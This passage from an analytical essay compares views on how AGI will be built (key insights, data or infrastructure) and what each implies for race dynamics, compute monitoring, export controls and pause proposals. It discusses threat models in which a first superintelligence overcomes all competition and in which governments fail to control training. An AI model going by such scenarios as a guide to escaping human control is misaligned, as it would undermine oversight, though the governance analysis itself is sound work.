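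Outsiders have little by which to judge Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, given his reluctance to discuss its ideas.

LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026. His approach is easier to assess because he published much of it before starting the company. In 2025, while still at Meta, he and his colleagues released V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from over a million hours of video. It predicts a compressed description of what will happen next in a scene instead of every pixel. After training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements, such as picking up an object, in laboratories it had no data from. Sixty-two hours is little practice for a new skill, but the million hours of video before it is about 11 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake.

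The newest of these companies is Discovery Loop, which plans to build AI that runs experiments. It raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round in December 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion*, 2026). Jeff Dean founded it with three other former leaders of Google's AI work, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals (Stanciuc, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, 2026). Le and Vinyals wrote an influential 2014 paper on machine translation with Sutskever. Their record makes the company worth watching, but they did that work at Google, with Google's computers.

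At the start of September, none of the four companies had a model in Epoch AI's index data, and Discovery Loop hadn't yet announced its funding.

These companies have few staff but a lot of money. $1 billion rents enough H100 time for about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and a quarter of peak speed. That is nearly the compute used to train Grok 4. Byrnes estimates that training an AGI would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost around $45,000 at the same rate. If he is right, each of these companies can already afford thousands of attempts but lacks the idea needed to build an AGI.

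The funding isn't evidence that any of their methods work. If a successful company would be worth $1 trillion, a valuation of $6 billion makes sense even with a 0.6% chance of success. Investors can also make money if a start-up finds a modest improvement and sells it, or if a larger company buys the start-up for its researchers.

### What could count against the key-insight view

Byrnes thinks a new method would look unimpressive until it was nearly complete, so he wouldn't expect a small group to have set any records yet. Someone who thinks AGI needs giant data centres would also have predicted the list of record holders, so the list can't show which of them is right. But it is evidence against a weaker version of his view, in which small groups find one valuable idea after another and briefly take the lead each time.

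A prediction that nothing will happen until it suddenly does is hard to test, but time provides some evidence. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that somebody would find the method in 5 to 25 years. Suppose the discovery is equally likely at any point between 2030 and 2050, and someone starts out 50% confident that it will happen in that period. If there is no sign of it by 2040, their confidence should fall to

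(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 33%

Waiting until 2030, on the other hand, would tell them nothing.

Small experiments could provide evidence sooner, because a method that learns as efficiently as a person should have an advantage when data is scarce, even while the system is too small to be useful. Researchers could test for this advantage using the setup of Kim and colleagues, who trained models on 200 million tokens. One of the longer runs would take about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP and cost around $30 in rented chips. Byrnes might object that his kind of AI wouldn't learn by predicting text, but it should then learn unfamiliar games well, or control a robot well after a few hours of practice. If Flapping Airplanes and its competitors spend several years and billions of dollars without a large improvement on any test of this kind, that would be moderate evidence that the missing idea is harder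 to find than they hoped, or doesn't exist.

The clearest evidence against Byrnes would be a descendant of today's language models that met his demanding standard for AGI by building a billion-dollar business unaided. That would show that developers didn't need the insight he thinks is missing to build AGI, even if a much more efficient algorithm remained undiscovered.

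## How each assumption changes the forecast of a race

If a few insights are enough for AGI, today's leading companies could lose to a little-known group. If AGI takes enormous data centres, one of those companies will probably build it first. The table shows the race to expect under each assumption taken alone.

| | Infrastructure view | Data view | Key-insight view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contenders | A handful, mostly in the US and China | The same leaders, plus followers who buy or copy data | Unknown before the discovery; tens of thousands once the method is public |
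| Likely lead | Months, and growing if AI does the research | A few months | Possibly decisive while the method is secret; perhaps weeks after it leaks |
| What a rival must obtain | Chips, electricity and money | Expert examples, practice tasks or a stronger model's outputs | The idea |
| How visible the work is | Very | Partly | Hardly at all |
| Policies that could work | Export controls, limits on training compute, inspections | Limits on data sales and distillation | Secrecy, limits on research, safety work done in advance |

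On the infrastructure view, the race has few contenders and could end up with fewer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta as probably the developers with the most compute. It estimates that together they had less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and grew a third faster than the world total each year, they would have about 80% within five years, leaving little for anyone else. The data view leaves room for more developers, though most would still need many chips to turn practice tasks into training data.

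If AGI depends on a few key insights, perhaps only one group will discover the method, but many more may be able to use it. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that once the method is known and developed, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

A lead in chips lasts because a rival can't quickly build a data centre of the same size. A lead in data seems to last a few months, judging by how closely open-weight models have followed closed ones. A secret method could put its discoverer too far ahead to catch, since everyone else would be improving the wrong kind of AI. But that lead could also end very quickly, because an employee can explain a simple idea in one conversation, while stealing a trained model means copying a file of perhaps several terabytes.

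Governments can find large data centres through permits, power connections and satellite images. Contracts and job advertisements reveal some of a developer's work on data. Work on a new method might be public too, but outsiders wouldn't know which of thousands of small experiments mattered.

These differences largely determine which policies could work. If AGI needs large infrastructure, a government that can count chips can limit who gets them and how much training is done on them. If it needs large datasets, a government could stop vendors from selling expert examples to foreign developers or require companies to make distillation harder, though a buyer can copy a dataset as easily as a model. If it needs only a few key insights, Byrnes thinks regulators have almost no chance of controlling people who experiment with small models and publish their results. He recommends preparing safety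 measures while the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant.

### Racing to the Precipice

The number of teams in a race, and what they know about one another, may also affect how careful they are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this. It has n teams and works as follows:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
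- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is its "enmity" towards its rivals. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If μ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of capability by skipping precautions, but if μ is large, the most capable team usually wins even when its rivals skip them.

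Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time. The gain and the cost balance when

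s × e/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(e × n)

with a maximum of 1. For two teams with e and μ both equal to 1, safety is 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Teams that know only their own capability take more risks when they are weak. When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the best two teams matters. The leader sets its safety at that gap divided by e, which is just enough to make it not worthwhile for the second team to take greater risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1:

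| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in all of these examples, and so does more information in most of them. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the first example, with two teams that know nothing and μ = 1, halving e removes it.

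The infrastructure view fits the model's small, fixed number of teams. Rivals can also estimate one another's chips, which brings them close to public information, the most dangerous case when e is 1. But a company with far more chips than anyone else could be careful, because with public information the leader's safety rises with its lead. The single finish line is less realistic on this view, because if several companies build similar systems within months of one another, coming second may not be much worse than winning.

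The key-insight view fits the finish line better, since the first system might quickly surpass everything else. It also fits the case where teams know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues defended that assumption by pointing out that researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would succeed. Ignorance lowers the risk in the model, but a large number of teams can outweigh this effect. With 1,000 teams, e = 1 and μ = 4, the formula gives a safety level of 0.4%. In reality, a group that didn't think it was close to AGI might have no reason to cut corners on safety, though it might not take many precautions either.

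The data view fits the model worst, because the model assumes that each team's capability is independent, but a developer that trains its AI on a rival's outputs gets better when the rival does.

Nobody has measured μ for AI, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model is most useful for showing that a policy can have opposite effects in different races. For example, publishing each developer's progress might build trust and lower enmity, but close rivals would also learn how much safety they would have to give up to win.

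### Two forecasts built on different premises

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) bases its scenario mostly on the infrastructure view. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. By August 2027, American companies together have 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%, nearly all of it used by DeepCent.

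In the scenario "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a model that has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, in February 2027. They take about 4% of the model's file from each of 25 servers, in less than two hours. Russia also steals algorithmic secrets but has no major AI project that could use them.

The stolen model doesn't put China ahead. By August, DeepCent is improving its algorithms at only about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. This is expected if AI systems do most of the research, because the same chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments. In the CES formula for research output, halving both inputs halves the output, however easily one input can replace the other.

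DeepCent is then two months behind. Its AI systems make research 10 times as fast, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain, so the gap grows each month by 15 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress. American officials have a plan to widen the gap further by giving OpenBrain its domestic rivals' data centres, which would raise its share of world compute to 50%.

Data and ideas matter in *AI 2027* too. OpenBrain spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks, and its AI researchers find better ways for models to reason and remember. But compute limits how fast research can go. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers working around the clock. They make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster because they don't have enough compute for experiments.

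The assumptions in *AI 2027* about how much compute the largest developers will have look reasonable so far. Dean (2025), in the scenario's supplement *Compute Forecast*, expected the two or three largest developers to each have 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already had 10–15% at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. To reach the top of Dean's range, equivalent to 20 million H100s, by the end of 2027, OpenAI's compute would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year, which is slower than its roughly fourfold annual growth through 2025. But this doesn't test the more important assumption that compute determines how fast automated research goes.

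If Byrnes is right, these shares are almost irrelevant to who builds AGI first. Dean expects the world to have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, so China's 10% would be 10 million. Byrnes expects researchers to train the new kind of AI on about ten H100s.

Governments would also get less warning. In *AI 2027*, the public can watch models improve for years and try some of them, though OpenBrain keeps its best ones to itself. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that superintelligence will probably arrive before anyone has put the new kind of AI to use, even inside the company that built it. Because the research would be cheap, the company wouldn't need early revenue, and its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. The first such AI could then be powerful enough to overcome all competition. Byrnes thinks a developer could slow down for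 safety only if it was far ahead and kept the algorithm secret, and that slowing down would gain months at best.

### How long governments could monitor training

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they decide they need to. It describes an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. Countries would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the few factories that make them, and check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

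Such an agreement works only while a dangerous system takes more hardware to train than someone could hide. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips. If the compute needed for the same capability falls a thousandfold, a run that took 10,000 chips would take 10 over the same period. With a yearly improvement factor of g, that takes

log(1,000) / log(g) years

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. A thousandfold drop takes 6.3 years with a threefold yearly improvement and 1.7 years with a 60-fold one. If chips also get 35% faster every year, the 6.3 years shorten to 4.9.

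These rates may not hold for small hardware. Most of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated depended on scale, so someone with a small cluster would have got much less of it. The 60-fold rate describes followers, who can distil existing models, so it is a poor guide to how soon someone with a hidden cluster could create a dangerous capability that no model yet had. A small cluster also has less memory, which limits the size of the model it can train.

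Progress may also run into limits. *AI 2027* gives an illustrative example in which the compute needed for a given capability halves another 5 to 10 times before levelling off, a total reduction of 32- to 1,024-fold. A thousandfold drop would be near the top of that range.

On the key-insight view, a new method could reduce the necessary compute all at once, perhaps after years in which the threshold seemed safe. The yearly rate is therefore the wrong basis for a forecast. Barnett recognises that such a method could make the whole approach obsolete and considers new methods almost impossible to reverse once they exist.

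He would therefore also restrict some AI research, which he thinks would probably be necessary to restrain progress for more than a few months. The number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so governments could interview them regularly about their work. These interviews would become much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

An agreement also has to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Even if training takes 10,000 chips, a few may be enough to run the finished model. The leading open-weight models take up only about one terabyte, so no government could be sure that a developer had deleted every copy.

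### Export controls

The case for US controls on AI chips depends heavily on the infrastructure view. If chips limit how fast China can develop AI, withholding them preserves an American lead. The controls may have less effect if data matters more, and very little if a few chips are enough.

In November 2026, the US tried to close a gap in these rules. The ban on selling advanced chips to China hadn't stopped Chinese developers from renting them in other countries. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their users. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face additional licence requirements.

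The new rule could noticeably reduce China's AI compute. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of that compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Dean expects China to have about 12% of the world's total. If his figure includes rented chips, losing a quarter would reduce China's share to 9%. The actual effect would probably be smaller, since some customers could get licences, hide their identity or buy other chips.

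Critics disagree about whether the chip export controls are too weak or too strict. ETV Bharat reports that many lawmakers consider them full of loopholes and want tighter rules. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that selling more chips to China, which would have earned Nvidia money, would benefit the US.

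Barnett concluded from his study of 36 innovations that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for the experiments. A shortage might even push researchers towards methods that need less compute. This is a good objection to relying on chip controls to keep ideas from spreading. It is a weaker argument that the controls don't work at all, because a country with fewer chips can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of them. Liang Wenfeng complained that the chip bans were DeepSeek's main problem, which suggests that they hindered the company.

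### Proposals to slow the pace

Slowing AI development requires much the same tools as stopping it, according to *The Closing Window*. A country that agrees to a slower pace needs to know that its rivals aren't secretly training larger models. A voluntary agreement among a few companies could start without inspections, but it would probably last only as long as their lead. Open-weight models have been roughly four to seven months behind the leaders' models, so if the leaders paused completely, others could catch up within a year.

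People who call for a slower pace assume that there are few important developers and that others can check what they do. Both assumptions fit the view that AGI needs large infrastructure. Barnett expects an agreement to be easiest while the US and China are the main AI powers and can persuade their allies to join. He cites the START treaties, under which the US and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. A data centre could be harder to inspect if it also does secret military work, and neither the US nor China is likely to accept such inspections today.

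Barnett also expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and voters to resist it if they come to depend on AI. Such opposition would make AI development harder to slow, but it doesn't show that slowing it would be a mistake.

Byrnes has a more basic criticism, although he would also prefer AGI to come later. He thinks campaigns to slow AI concentrate on language models, while the most dangerous work is the search for something to replace them. Researchers doing that work can present themselves as allies of the campaigners, because they don't like language models either, and might even describe their own methods as more controllable or robust. If Byrnes is right, a pause in large training runs could shift money and talent towards their research. The pause could still delay a new method if it needs more compute than he expects.

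### When a large company finds the insight first

The key-insight and infrastructure views can both be right if the missing insight needs a lot of hardware at first. In a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt describes a new kind of AI that starts out needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning and gradually becomes as efficient as the brain. If a lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, as estimated earlier, the first training run would take 10^27 FLOP.

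A company with OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could do that in about 17 days, using all its chips at 40% of their peak speed. A group with 1,000 H100s would need 79 years. If researchers then made the method 1,000 times as efficient, the group could finish in 29 days. Greenblatt expects the move from big clusters to a gaming chip to take more than a year.

During that period, only organisations with large data centres could compete, even if everyone knew the method. Export controls would still hold back a rival that had stolen the idea, and inspectors could detect the largest training runs. But governments couldn't rely on these measures for long, because the first successful systems might help make the method more efficient. Keeping the idea secret would matter more than it does for most of today's small improvements, since a single leak could give every other large developer the idea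 it lacked.

The discoverer could also use its installed chips to run a large workforce of AGIs. If Byrnes is right that 10^14 FLOP per second is enough for a human-level AGI, 1.7 million H100s at peak speed could run about 17 million copies, while a basement group's ten H100s could run only 100. Even if both had found the same algorithm, the large company could immediately put millions of copies to work on research, business or finding security flaws. This advantage grows as companies build more data centres for language models.

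The discoverer might not keep the advantage. Google's researchers invented the transformer and published it, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-4. A large company that understood the importance of its discovery might keep it secret, but its employees could still leave or talk.

A well-funded start-up could also find the method first. With $1 billion, it could rent nearly half the computing power needed for the first training run. To pay for the rest, the founders would have to convince investors or a larger company that the method worked, and might have to reveal part of it to do so.
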